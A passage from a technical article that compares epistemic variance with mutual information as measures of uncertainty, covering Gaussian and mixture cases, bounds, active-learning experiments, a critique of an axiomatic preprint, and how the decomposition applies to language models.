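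The two measures rank the inputs in the same order, so they agree on which input is most uncertain, and any threshold on one has an equivalent threshold on the other. For example, flagging every input with an epistemic variance above 4 is the same as flagging every input with a mutual information above 0.347 nats. The measures can disagree when averaged over several inputs. The inputs x = 1 and x = −15 have a higher average epistemic variance than x = −9 and x = 11 (8.80 against 6.93) but a lower average mutual information (0.435 against 0.503 nats). The measures can also disagree when comparing tasks with different noise. With a flat prior, doubling the noise's standard deviation would quadruple every epistemic variance in the table and leave the mutual information unchanged.

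### Gaussian processes and several observations

A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. It does not assume a fixed form for the function, but the posterior over the mean at each x is still Gaussian, so the logarithmic link holds with the process's posterior variance as $V_e$. *Active Learning with Weak Supervision for Gaussian Processes* (2022) derives the same formula with a noise variance that may depend on x. When it does, the two formulations can rank inputs differently.

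*Bayesian Active Learning with Fully Bayesian Gaussian Processes* (2022) states that when noise is constant, BALD selects the input with the largest predictive variance. The entropy of a Gaussian grows with the logarithm of its variance, not in proportion to the variance as the paper states in its derivation. The conclusion is still correct because it requires only that entropy increase with variance.

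For several observations, the information adds up one logarithm at a time. *Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimisation with Continuous Approximations* (2017) quotes the formula from earlier work by Srinivas and colleagues:

$$I=\tfrac12\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln\Big(1+\frac{V_{e,t-1}(x_t)}{V_a}\Big),$$

where $V_{e,t-1}(x_t)$ is the epistemic variance at the t-th input after the first t − 1 observations. In the regression example, a first observation at x = −15 provides 0.837 nats and a second one at the same place 0.297, for a total of 1.134. Taking the second at x = 17, equally far out on the other side, provides 0.353 instead, for a total of 1.190. The initial epistemic variances add up to 34.7 for either pair, so their sum misses the difference.

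The two formulations agree again if the learner recalculates the epistemic variance before each choice. It doesn't need to wait for the outcomes, because the posterior variance in these models depends on where the observations are but not on their values. *A Framework and Benchmark for Deep Batch Active Learning for Regression* (2022) proves the general version for Gaussian processes. A learner that builds a batch one input at a time gets the same batch whether it adds the input that most increases the mutual information or the one that gives the largest determinant of the outputs' covariance matrix. Correlated outputs make that determinant smaller, so the learner is less likely to choose redundant inputs.

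### Other posteriors over the mean

If the noise is still Gaussian and constant but the posterior over the mean has some other shape, a weaker relation survives. Guo, Shamai and Verdú, in *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels*, studied a signal received with added Gaussian noise. Their signal corresponds to the mean $\mu(\theta)$ and the received value to y. In these terms, their result is

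$$I(y;\theta)=\tfrac12\int_0^{1/V_a}R(u)\,du,$$

where $R(u)$ is the variance of the mean that would remain, on average, after observing y with noise of variance 1/u.

When the noise is very large, an observation removes almost none of the epistemic variance, so R is close to $V_e$ and the mutual information is close to $V_e/(2V_a)$, whatever the shape of the posterior. R can only fall as the noise decreases, so $V_e/(2V_a)$ is an upper bound on the mutual information. The approximate formula for Gaussian ensembles given by Bülte and colleagues reduces to this bound when all the models predict the same noise variance. The higher derivatives given in *Estimation in Gaussian Noise* (2010) show that the second term of the expansion, $-V_e^2/(4V_a^2)$, also depends only on the variance, and that shape first matters in the third term, through skewness.

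The earlier example of two equally likely lines, predicting N(0,1) and N(2,1), has $V_e=V_a=1$. The logarithmic formula gives 0.347 nats, close to the exact 0.337, although a posterior with only two possible values is far from Gaussian. With means of 0 and 4, $V_e$ is 4, and the formula gives 0.805 nats, compared with an exact value of 0.633. A Gaussian posterior with $V_e=3$ and the same $V_a$ would have a smaller epistemic variance but a higher mutual information, 0.693 nats. Variance and mutual information can therefore rank inputs differently when the posterior's shape differs between inputs.

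### Bounds without Gaussian assumptions

Among all distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the largest entropy:

$$H[y]\le\tfrac12\ln\big(2\pi e\,\mathrm{Var}[y]\big).$$

To prove this, let p be any density with mean m and variance v, and let g be the Gaussian with the same mean and variance. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p\,\|\,g]$ equals $-H[p]-\mathbb{E}_p[\ln g(y)]$ and cannot be negative, so $H[p]\le-\mathbb{E}_p[\ln g(y)]$. Since $-\ln g(y)=\tfrac12\ln(2\pi v)+(y-m)^2/(2v)$, the right-hand side equals $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi v)+\tfrac12$, which is the bound. If the noise is Gaussian with constant variance, applying the bound to the total entropy shows that the logarithmic formula never underestimates the mutual information, whatever the posterior over the mean.

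Variance gives no lower bound on entropy. If y is equally likely to lie near −10 or 10, with a standard deviation of 0.01 around each, its variance is 100 but its entropy is −2.49 nats, compared with 3.72 nats for a Gaussian with the same variance.

A second bound relates the two epistemic measures directly, provided that y lies in a range of width B:

$$V_e\le\frac{B^2}{2}\,I(y;\theta).$$

The proof uses the *total variation distance* between two distributions, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Pinsker's inequality states that this distance is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. Moving a probability of δ from one end of the range to the other changes the mean by Bδ, and no other move of that much probability changes it more, so the means of two distributions differ by at most B times their total variation distance. (*An Information-Theoretic Analysis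 of Thompson Sampling* (2014) gives this step in full.) For each hypothesis, therefore,

$$\big(\mu(\theta)-\bar\mu\big)^2\le\frac{B^2}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(y\mid\theta)\,\|\,p(y)\big],$$

and averaging over the posterior gives the bound.

For the box of 90% and 10% coins, B = 1 and the epistemic variance is 0.16, compared with an upper bound of 0.184. The bound is much weaker when the hypotheses' means are close together relative to the range. On a scale from 0 to 100, an epistemic standard deviation of 10 guarantees only that the mutual information is at least 0.02 nats.

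High epistemic variance on a bounded scale thus implies some mutual information, but mutual information can be high even when epistemic variance is low or zero. This can happen when hypotheses have the same mean but differ in other ways. Suppose one hypothesis predicts exactly 0.5 and an equally likely one predicts 0 or 1 with equal probability. The epistemic variance is zero, yet a single observation reveals which hypothesis is right, so the mutual information is ln 2. Bülte and colleagues make the same point about Gaussian models that differ only in their noise variance. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris, 2026) makes it about hypotheses that have the same mean and variance but different peaks. Mutual information can also be high when the means differ only slightly, because a tiny difference is easy to detect when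 there is little noise. Two equally likely hypotheses that predict exactly 0.500 and exactly 0.501 also have a mutual information of ln 2, with an epistemic variance of 0.00000025.

### Variance as a cheap substitute for information

In *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, Russo and Van Roy (2014) used this bound to reduce computation. They consider an agent that repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. Its *regret* is the reward it loses by not always taking the best action. Their method picks actions to minimise the squared expected regret divided by the information gained about which action is best. Calculating that information can require difficult integrals at every step.

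For rewards between 0 and 1, the Pinsker bound shows that the information is at least twice a variance, so Russo and Van Roy also tried dividing squared regret by this variance. The variance measures how much an action's expected reward depends on which action is best. A small ratio of squared regret to variance guarantees a small ratio of squared regret to information. They therefore proved that the variance-based method, which takes less computation, satisfies the same general limits on the information ratio, such as half the number of actions.

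In a simulation with ten actions, yes/no rewards and 1,000 rounds, the average regret was 18.0 with mutual information and 18.1 with variance. It was 28.1 with Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the current probability that it is the best. The near-tie is less surprising for yes/no rewards than it would be for general numbers, because the mean of a yes/no reward determines its whole distribution, so hypotheses can differ only in the mean they predict. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) later used similar variance bounds to speed up the choice of actions in reinforcement learning.

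This work deals with uncertainty about which action is best, whereas epistemic uncertainty in the two decompositions concerns θ as a whole. The bound has the same form for both, but the agent may behave differently. Russo and Van Roy describe a shop that can display any number of products to a customer with unknown tastes. Displaying everything is always best, so the shop does not need to learn the customer's tastes. An agent rewarded for information about θ would still keep withholding products to find out how the customer ranks the rest.

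### The second-order approximation for categories

For categories, the label scores proposed by Toure and Stephens add up to approximately the mutual information. They come from expanding the entropy of one hypothesis's prediction, $p$, around the pooled prediction, $\bar p$:

$$H[p]\approx H[\bar p]-\sum_k(1+\ln\bar p_k)(p_k-\bar p_k)-\frac12\sum_k\frac{(p_k-\bar p_k)^2}{\bar p_k}.$$

Averaging over the posterior removes the middle term, because $p_k-\bar p_k$ averages to zero. The left-hand side becomes the aleatoric entropy, and subtracting it from $H[\bar p]$ leaves

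$$I(y;\theta)\approx\sum_k\frac{\mathrm{Var}_\theta[p_k]}{2\bar p_k}.$$

For a yes/no outcome, this equals half the epistemic share of the total variance. The logarithmic relation for Gaussians also reduces to about half the epistemic share when that share is small.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) explains the resemblance between the two measures by their common form, *Bregman information*. This is the average of a convex function of the probabilities over the hypotheses, minus the function's value at the pooled prediction. It equals the label-wise variance when the function is the sum of squared probabilities, and the mutual information when the function is negative entropy. The sum of squares has constant curvature, while negative entropy has curvature $1/p_k$, which gives the weights in the approximation. If the pooled prediction is uniform over K labels, every weight is K/2, so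 the approximation is K/2 times the label-wise variance.

The approximation is accurate when the hypotheses nearly agree, but it can fail badly when they don't. In the last row of this table, a label has probability 1 under 1% of the hypotheses and 0 under the rest.

| Case | Approximation (nats) | Exact mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Coins with 40% and 60% heads | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| The earlier question with answers A, B and C | 0.203 | 0.223 |
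| Coins with 10% and 90% heads | 0.320 | 0.368 |
| A coin that always lands the same, unknown way | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| A rare label with an all-or-nothing probability | 0.500 | 0.056 |

The approximation can be too low by at most a factor of two. Since $\ln t\le t-1$ for every positive $t$, the mutual information is at most $\sum_k\mathrm{Var}[p_k]/\bar p_k$, which is twice the approximation. The approximation can be too high by any factor. As the label in the last row becomes rarer, the approximation stays at 0.5 while the mutual information falls towards zero.

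To detect such failures, Toure and Stephens compare the next term of the expansion with the one they keep. For each label, they compute the ratio $\rho_k=|m_{3,k}|/(3\bar p_k\mathrm{Var}[p_k])$, where $m_{3,k}$ is the average cubed deviation of $p_k$ from its mean. They treat values above 0.3 as a warning, and the rare label in the table has a value of about 33. They do not add the next term to the score because it can make the score negative. The ratio detects only lopsided disagreement, so it is exactly zero for the coin that always lands the same way, even though the approximation is 28% too low there.

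## When do they disagree, and what does each one miss?

Epistemic variance and mutual information can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. Epistemic variance depends only on how far apart the hypotheses' means are. Mutual information depends on how well one observation of y would distinguish the hypotheses, however they differ. Once their predictions no longer overlap, moving them further apart doesn't change the mutual information. The two measures disagree when the noise varies between inputs, when the hypotheses have equal means or lie far apart, and when the units change.

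### Noise that changes between inputs

Epistemic variance and mutual information rank inputs in the same order under constant Gaussian noise and a Gaussian posterior over the mean, but the order can reverse if the noise variance depends on the input. Suppose the epistemic variance $V_e$ is 1 and the noise variance $V_a$ is 0.01 at input A, while both are 4 at input B. The mutual information at each input is still $\tfrac12\ln(1+V_e/V_a)$, which gives ½ ln 101 = 2.31 nats at A and ½ ln 2 = 0.35 nats at B. Epistemic variance is four times as large at B, but mutual information is nearly seven times as large at A.

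The best input to observe next depends on the aim. One observation at A would cut the variance of the mean there from 1 to 0.0099, and one at B would cut it from 4 to 2. The observation at B removes about twice as much variance, so it is better for reducing the squared error of the two means. But the observation at A provides far more information about θ. Since n observations at B provide ½ ln(1 + n) nats, it would take 100 of them to match one at A.

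Mutual information is also sensitive to errors in the estimated noise. If a model underestimated the noise variance at A by a factor of ten, the mutual information would rise from 2.31 to 3.45 nats, while the epistemic variance would stay at 1.

### Equal means, different spreads

Suppose two equally likely hypotheses predict N(0,1) and N(0,9). Both means are 0, so the epistemic variance is 0 and the variance decomposition treats the total variance of 5 as aleatoric.

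The two hypotheses have entropies of 1.419 and 2.518 nats, which average 1.968. Numerical integration gives 2.155 nats for the pooled prediction, so the mutual information is 0.186 nats. An outcome of 0 would raise the narrow hypothesis's probability to 75%, and an outcome of 4 would raise the wide one's to 99.8%.

More data would show which hypothesis is right, so this uncertainty is epistemic by definition. The probability that y exceeds 3 is 0.1% under the narrow hypothesis and 16% under the wide one. Someone who took the zero epistemic variance to mean that no more data were needed would stop collecting data before learning which probability is right.

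Variance can detect the disagreement if the user applies it to a different quantity, such as y². The mean of y² is 1 under one hypothesis and 9 under the other, so y² has an epistemic variance of 16. But the user has to know in advance that the hypotheses might differ in their spread. If they differ in the number or position of their peaks, the user may need another quantity. Mutual information detects all these differences without requiring the user to choose a quantity.

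### Hypotheses that are far apart

For N(0,1) and N(20,1), again equally likely, the epistemic variance is 100 and the mutual information is ln 2 = 0.693 nats. If the second mean is 6 instead of 20, the epistemic variance drops to 9, but the mutual information only drops to 0.689 nats. The mutual information barely changes because one observation almost always identifies the right hypothesis in both cases, which leaves hardly any more information to gain.

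The distance between the means matters to someone who has to act before the observation arrives. The best single guess has an expected squared error of 10 when the means are 0 and 6, and 101 when they are 0 and 20, but mutual information is nearly the same in both cases.

Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the posterior over hypotheses, which is ln M for M equally likely hypotheses. When y is a label, mutual information also cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of labels. Gillis and Trappenberg say its main limitation is that it understates the disagreement between ensemble members whose predictions are diffuse but distinct.

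The ln M limit on an ensemble's mutual information is partly an artefact, because the posterior that the ensemble represents is usually continuous. In the earlier regression table, the exact mutual information at x = −31 was 1.449 nats, which an ensemble of four models could never reach, since ln 4 is 1.386. Far from the examples, the ensemble's estimates would level off, so different inputs would get nearly equal values even though the exact mutual information keeps rising. The epistemic variance of the same four models would continue to grow with distance.

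### Changes of units

Multiplying y by a constant c multiplies all three variances by c². It adds ln c to both the total and aleatoric entropies, so their difference, the mutual information, does not change. For the two lines that predict N(0,1) and N(2,1) with y in metres, converting y to centimetres raises the total variance from 2 to 20,000 and the total entropy from 1.756 to 6.361 nats, while the mutual information stays at 0.337 nats.

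Rescaling does not change how any of these measures ranks inputs, but it changes the ratio of mutual information to total entropy. That ratio is 19% in metres, 5% in centimetres, and negative in kilometres, where the total entropy is −5.15 nats. The epistemic share of the variance is 50% in every unit. The mutual information $I$ also gives a unit-free share, $1-e^{-2I}$, which is 49% here and equals the epistemic share of the variance in the Gaussian case.

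Transformations other than rescaling can also change the variance ranking. Suppose the hypotheses predict a price of about $1 or $3 for one item and about $100 or $110 for another, with little noise. The epistemic variances are 1 and 25. If the model predicts the logarithm of the price instead, they are 0.30 and 0.002, so the first item is now more uncertain. Mutual information is the same for the price and its logarithm because either can be computed from the other. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* gives the general reason, which is that the transformation adds the same amount to the log-loss and to the differential entropy, so divergences between predictions don't change.

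### An axiomatic comparison

In a 2025 preprint, Bülte and colleagues compared the two formulations against six axioms that they argue any measure of uncertainty in regression should satisfy. They assume that every hypothesis predicts the same kind of distribution, such as a Gaussian, and that the posterior is a distribution over that distribution's parameters. The table lists simplified versions of the axioms and whether each formulation satisfies them, according to the preprint.

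| Axiom | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A0: no component is negative | Met | Met only by the epistemic part |
| A1: epistemic uncertainty is zero only if a single hypothesis remains | Violated | Met |
| A2: epistemic uncertainty is lowest for a single hypothesis and highest for a posterior with infinite variance | Met if the predicted mean is linear in a parameter | Only the lower limit holds |
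| A3: for a single hypothesis, aleatoric uncertainty rises with its variance | Met | Met for some families, including Gaussians |
| A4: spreading the posterior around the same mean raises epistemic and total uncertainty | Can leave both unchanged | Leaves the total unchanged |
| A5: shifting the posterior without changing its spread leaves epistemic uncertainty unchanged | Met if the predicted mean is linear in a parameter | Violated |

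The variance measure of epistemic uncertainty fails A1 and the strict form of A4 because it stays at zero when the predicted means are equal, however widely the posterior over the noise variance σ² spreads.

The counterexamples for entropy are more varied. For A0, Bülte and colleagues use an exponential distribution, a common model of waiting times, with rate 2e. Its entropy is −ln 2, or −0.693 nats. For A2, they compare two posteriors over the rate of an exponential distribution. The posterior with infinite variance has an epistemic value of 0.37 nats, lower than the 0.52 nats of the one with finite variance. For A5, they use a Gaussian with known mean and a uniform posterior over σ². Shifting that posterior upwards without widening it lowers the epistemic value from 0.0226 to 0.0010 nats.

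They conclude that variance meets more of the axioms and is easier to interpret, but acknowledge that the choice of axioms is debatable. Goring, Paoletti and colleagues (2026), in *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions*, object that the axioms use variance to define which distributions are more uncertain, which almost guarantees that variance will do well. A3 is the clearest example because it requires aleatoric uncertainty to increase with variance. They also point to the Cauchy distribution, which has no variance because its tails are so heavy, even though some Cauchy distributions are clearly more concentrated than others.

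### The preprint's definition of total entropy

The preprint's entropy results have a further problem because it defines total entropy by averaging the hypotheses' parameters instead of their probabilities, the same shortcut that it uses for its ensemble formula. For N(0,1) and N(2,1), this gives the entropy of N(1,1) rather than that of the pooled prediction.

As with the formula, the epistemic part is 0.5 nats instead of 0.337. (The formula printed for ensembles has a misplaced factor of 1/M and gives 0.75 if taken literally.) The parts also don't sum to the total entropy. The entropy of N(1,1) is 1.419 nats, the same as the aleatoric part, so the difference between the two entropies is zero, although the preprint equates it with the epistemic part.

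The upper limit on mutual information is one of the main differences between the two formulations, and the definition also removes it. For N(0,1) and N(20,1), the definition gives a mutual information of 50 nats.

Most of the verdicts stay the same after the correction. Those for A0, A1 and A3 don't depend on how the hypotheses are pooled, provided that different parameters give different predictions. For A2, the published numbers depend on the definition, but another example leads to the same verdict. In this example, the predicted mean is exactly 0 with probability 0.999 and otherwise comes from a heavy-tailed distribution with infinite variance. With unit noise, the exact mutual information is below 0.01 nats, compared with 0.347 nats for a Gaussian posterior with variance 1. A5 is still violated, because raising noise variances of 1 and 9 by 10 each reduces the exact mutual information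 from 0.186 to 0.018 nats.

The verdict on A4 does change. According to the preprint, spreading the posterior never changes total entropy because the average parameter stays the same, so entropy satisfies a weak version of the axiom, under which the total must not fall. But the correct definition of total entropy is the entropy of the pooled prediction, which can rise or fall. Replacing N(1,1) with an equal mixture of N(0,1) and N(2,1) raises it from 1.419 to 1.756 nats. Replacing N(0,5) with an equal mixture of N(0,1) and N(0,9) lowers it from 2.224 to 2.155 nats, because the variance stays at 5 and a Gaussian has the largest entropy for its variance. Total entropy therefore violates even the weak version of the axiom.

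Bülte and colleagues published the study at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026. The published abstract describes "a general parametric formulation", while the preprint's refers to exponential families, a class that includes the Gaussian. The published abstract does not define total entropy, so the corrections above apply to the preprint.

### Is negative entropy a fault?

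Bülte and colleagues argue that zero uncertainty should mean complete knowledge, so a negative value has no natural meaning. Differential entropy has no lower limit, so adding a constant cannot rule out negative values. Total uncertainty can also be smaller than its epistemic part. For example, two equally likely hypotheses with means 0 and 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1 have an aleatoric entropy of −0.88 nats and a mutual information (the epistemic part) of 0.69 nats, for a total of −0.19 nats.

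Negative differential entropy is arguably not a fault, because the sign depends on the units. Differential entropy is the logarithm of a distribution's effective width, so it is negative whenever that width is less than one unit. Exponentiating it always gives a positive number. *An Entropy-based Coefficient of Determination with Adjustment of Optimization Bias* (2026) defines an "entropic variance", $e^{2H[y]}$, and proves that it is proportional to ordinary variance among distributions that differ only in location and scale. The constant is 2πe, or about 17.1, for Gaussians and 12 for uniform distributions.

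After exponentiation, the parts multiply instead of adding:

$$e^{2H[y]}=e^{2\,\mathbb{E}_\theta[H[y\mid\theta]]}\times e^{2I(y;\theta)}.$$

Dividing by 2πe puts the result on the same scale as a Gaussian's variance. The two lines then have an aleatoric value of 1 and an epistemic factor of 1.96, which multiply to a total of 1.96, close to the ordinary variance of 2. For N(0,1) and N(20,1), the total is 4, compared with a variance of 101. Exponentiation prevents negative values, but the total still hardly increases with distance once the distributions barely overlap.

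Goring and colleagues use a different form of the same remedy, although they agree that a valid measure cannot be negative. They measure uncertainty by the size of the smallest region that contains a chosen share of the probability. The logarithm of this size is closely related to entropy, but the measure is less sensitive to the tails because it leaves out the rest of the probability.

Negative entropy therefore seems mainly a presentation problem. It makes plots and ratios hard to read and prevents direct comparison with variance, but it does not affect how entropy ranks inputs.

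### Is the location-shift result a fault?

A5 extends the earlier argument about shifted label probabilities to regression. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) argues that epistemic uncertainty should measure only how much an agent knows, not the aleatoric uncertainty that this knowledge implies. Bülte and colleagues apply the same reasoning to noise. If every candidate value of σ² rises by the same amount, the hypotheses differ as much as before, so only the aleatoric part should change.

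Whether they disagree as much as before depends on how we describe the noise. Variances of 1 and 9 differ by 8, as do variances of 11 and 19, but the standard deviations differ by 2 in the first pair and only 1.04 in the second. The axiom therefore requires equal epistemic uncertainty for the two pairs when the parameter is σ², but not when it is σ. If the parameter is ln σ, a shift multiplies every standard deviation by the same factor, and mutual information does not change. Variances of 11 and 99 give 0.186 nats, just like 1 and 9. In this example, entropy violates A5 when the parameter is σ² but satisfies it when the parameter is ln σ.

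Variance satisfies A5 here only because its epistemic part is zero both before and after the shift. This is weak evidence in its favor, because the same zero makes it violate A1.

The fall in mutual information is also justified, because an observation distinguishes variances of 1 and 9 much better than variances of 11 and 19. The drop from 0.186 to 0.018 nats measures that difference. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* argues more broadly against judging the measures by axioms, on the grounds that each measure follows from a choice of loss function, so differences between them are not contradictions. That seems right for A5, since the amount an observation would reveal need not stay the same when the noise shifts. A user who needs to know how much the hypotheses' means differ has no reason to want the answer in nats.

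### Measures between the two

Other losses give measures that avoid some of these limitations. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) derives measures from the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a loss that compares the predicted cumulative distribution with the actual outcome. Under this score, a prediction's uncertainty is half the expected absolute distance between two independent draws from the predicted distribution.

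The epistemic part of the CRPS measure is its value for the pooled prediction minus its average over the individual hypotheses. This is 0.067 for N(0,1) and N(0,9), where epistemic variance is zero, and 4.72 for N(0,1) and N(20,1), where mutual information has reached its limit. The measure has the units of y, so it still depends on scale, and once the hypotheses are far apart it grows in proportion to the distance between them.

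In *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression*, Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2026) propose a broader family of such measures based on kernel scores, which replace absolute distance with other ways of comparing two outcomes. They find that these measures have different trade-offs and that the choice between them should depend on the task.

### A lower bound on mutual information

Mutual information is hard to compute in regression when hypotheses predict distributions with several peaks, because neither the pooled entropy nor the individual entropies have a closed formula. Guilhoto and colleagues replace these entropies with bounds that are quick to compute. Their hypotheses are the members of an ensemble of *mixture density networks*, neural networks that predict a weighted sum of Gaussians instead of a single Gaussian.

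For a mixture with weights $\pi_i$, means $\mu_i$ and variances $v_i$, the entropy is at least

$$H_{\text{low}}=-\sum_i\pi_i\ln\sum_j\pi_j\,N(\mu_i;\,\mu_j,\,v_i+v_j),$$

where $N(a;m,v)$ is the density at $a$ of a Gaussian with mean m and variance v. The bound holds because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, and the average density of one Gaussian under another has the simple form shown. The entropy is also at most

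$$H_{\text{up}}=\sum_i\pi_i\Big(-\ln\pi_i+\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\,v_i)\Big),$$

which is the joint entropy of the outcome and the component that produced it. This bound is exact when the components do not overlap. Guilhoto and colleagues apply the lower bound to the pooled prediction and the upper bound to each network, then subtract the average of the latter from the former. The result cannot exceed the mutual information.

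The table compares this lower bound with the exact value for pairs of equally likely hypotheses. The last column shows the preprint's average-parameter value, which is an upper bound. All values except the variances are in nats.

| Hypotheses | Epistemic variance | Lower bound | Exact mutual information | Average-parameter value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0,1) and N(0,1) | 0 | −0.153 | 0 | 0 |
| N(0,1) and N(0,9) | 0 | −0.071 | 0.186 | 0.255 |
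| N(0,1) and N(2,1) | 1 | 0.226 | 0.337 | 0.5 |
| N(0,1) and N(20,1) | 100 | 0.540 | 0.693 | 50 |

The lower bound puts the four cases in the same order as the exact values, but it can be negative, and the problem grows with the number of outputs. Even when the Gaussians are perfectly separated, each output lowers the bound by ½(1 − ln 2) = 0.153 nats. With M equally weighted networks and N outputs, the bound therefore cannot exceed ln M − 0.153N. Guilhoto and colleagues used eight networks, so the ceiling is 1.93 nats for one output, −0.38 for 16 and −0.99 for 20. Because mutual information is never negative, the bound does not constrain its size on their tasks with 16 and 20 outputs and can only be used to rank inputs.

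Overlapping components can distort that ranking. If a network represents one Gaussian as two identical components, each with half the weight, its prediction stays the same but the upper bound on its entropy rises by ln 2 (0.693 nats). If every network does this at one input, the score there falls by the same amount. Guilhoto and colleagues acknowledge that their entropy bounds may be loose in some settings.

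### Three tests with several peaks

Guilhoto and colleagues tested the bound in active learning. Each task had a pool of 50,000 inputs and 100 initial labels, and they repeated each run with five random seeds. They compared the bound with choosing inputs at random, by epistemic variance, by Core-Set and by BAIT. Core-Set spreads its choices evenly over the network's internal representation of the inputs, while BAIT uses gradients from the network's last layer to estimate how much each label would improve the parameters. They scored each method by its average negative log-likelihood on test data, where lower is better.

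The first task had 10 inputs and 16 outputs drawn from a mixture of three Gaussians. One component dominated near the centre of the input space, and several mattered further out. After 1,100 labels, the lower-bound method scored 31.1 and Core-Set 30.6 (lower is better). The difference was within the variation between seeds, and both beat the other three methods. The true distribution would have scored 22.98, and a network that predicted a single Gaussian scored 47.76 even when trained on the whole pool.

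The second task simulated five linked particles, each of which could move between two valleys. A particle stays in its starting valley when there is little random motion, but with more it may end up in either, so the predicted distribution of its position has two peaks. The 20 outputs were the five particles' positions at four times. The third task imitated a materials problem in which a mixture of three ingredients settles into one of several phases, and its single output depended on the phase.

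| Method | Particles (1,100 labels) | Materials (550 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on mutual information | 71 | 1.99 |
| Epistemic variance | 122 | 2.06 |
| BAIT | 281 | 2.19 |
| Core-Set | 304 | 1.99 |
| Random | 518 | 2.21 |

Mutual information clearly beat variance on the particle task, where the variation between seeds was 8 for the lower bound and 11 for variance. Epistemic variance was still the second-best method there, far ahead of Core-Set and BAIT. On the materials task, mutual information's advantage was only 0.07, and the true distribution would have scored 1.33.

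Guilhoto and colleagues attribute the result on the particle task to disagreement about peaks, since two networks can agree on a particle's average position but not on which valleys it might occupy. Differences in noise could also explain the result. The strength of the random motion was one of the inputs, so the noise varied widely across the pool, and that alone can make the two measures choose different inputs. Also ranking inputs by $\tfrac12\ln(1+V_e/V_a)$, or a version of it for several outputs, would have helped separate the two explanations, because this baseline adjusts for noise but uses only means and variances.

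Their explanation for Core-Set's poor result is also uncertain, because they say that the arrangement of the inputs does not show where the predictions have several peaks, but elsewhere say that the boundary "lives directly in input space". All three tasks are synthetic, as they acknowledge, because no standard benchmark exists for active learning with multi-peaked numerical outputs.

The variance decomposition can still be useful when outcomes have several peaks. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026), by researchers at Google, uses it for active learning on such data and reports better accuracy with substantially fewer labels. The paper mainly addresses the shape of each hypothesis's prediction. A single Gaussian fitted to outcomes near 0 and 1 peaks near 0.5, where there may be no data, and needs a large variance to cover both groups. The paper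 instead predicts quantiles or the probabilities of narrow ranges, then splits the variance as usual.

Epistemic variance can work in such cases because hypotheses with different peaks often have different means. If outcomes lie near 0 or 1 and the hypotheses give different probabilities for a 1, their means differ by about as much as those probabilities. Epistemic variance fails when the differences cancel in the mean. For example, if one hypothesis has equally weighted peaks at −1 and 1 and another has them at −2 and 2, both means are 0.

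## What plays the part of the unknown parameter in a language model?

A deployed language model has one fixed set of weights. If θ stands for those weights, the posterior gives probability 1 to a single value, so the mutual information and the epistemic variance are both zero. Lin and colleagues point out that all the uncertainty then counts as aleatoric, even when it reflects missing knowledge. For example, a model that gives a 50% chance to each of two possible birth years would get the same split as a model predicting a fair coin flip.

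To get an epistemic term above zero, researchers have to vary something, such as the weights, the examples in the prompt or the wording of the question. The arithmetic works whatever they choose. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, prove a general version. Let W be the thing that varies and let U be any concave measure of uncertainty, meaning that pooling several distributions never gives less uncertainty than they have on average. Then

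$$U[p(y)]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_W\big[U[p(y\mid W)]\big]}_{\text{within}}+\underbrace{U[p(y)]-\mathbb{E}_W\big[U[p(y\mid W)]\big]}_{\text{between}},$$

and neither term is negative if U itself is not. Entropy and variance are both concave, so the identity covers both formulations. The between-term measures how much the prediction depends on W, and the within-term is the average uncertainty that remains when W is fixed.

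The identity holds whether or not W is an unknown fact about the world. The between-term is epistemic in the usual sense only if more data would identify the correct W. The hidden task in in-context learning would meet this condition, but nobody can sample it directly, so most methods vary something easier to control.

### Weights

Varying the weights comes closest to the Bayesian definition, but training a large language model several times takes too much compute. Fine-tuning several copies of one pre-trained model takes less, often because only small added matrices called LoRA adapters are trained. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) used fine-tuned copies of two small Gemma models on AmbigQA, a set of factual questions labelled as ambiguous or unambiguous. The paper measured performance by AUROC, here the probability that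 a score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On the 830 unambiguous questions, the mutual information of the larger model's copies had an AUROC of 0.697, and their average entropy had an AUROC of 0.836. Fine-tuned copies share everything the model learned in pre-training, so they probably disagree less than separately trained models would.

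Grünefeld and colleagues avoid an ensemble altogether by asking how much the probability of an answer would change if the weights changed slightly. Let $g$ be the gradient of that probability with respect to the weights. For small changes the probability is approximately linear in the weights, so

$$\mathrm{Var}_\theta[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\approx g^\top\Sigma\,g\approx\sigma^2\lVert g\rVert^2 .$$

Here Σ is the posterior covariance of the weights. For a large model it has too many entries to compute, and estimating it requires training data that are usually unavailable. The second approximation therefore assumes that all weights are equally uncertain and that errors in different weights are uncorrelated. The expression then reduces to the squared length of the gradient, which can be computed with one forward and one backward pass.

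In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) give a further, practical reason to use variance instead of mutual information, which they write "has no tractable estimator" for models of this size. That may be too strong, because under the same two approximations, the second-order formula for categories gives a mutual information of about $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_k p_k\lVert\nabla\ln p_k\rVert^2$. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, but it is an average over the model's own predictions, so a few sampled tokens could estimate it. Variance still takes less computation because it needs a gradient only for the token of interest.

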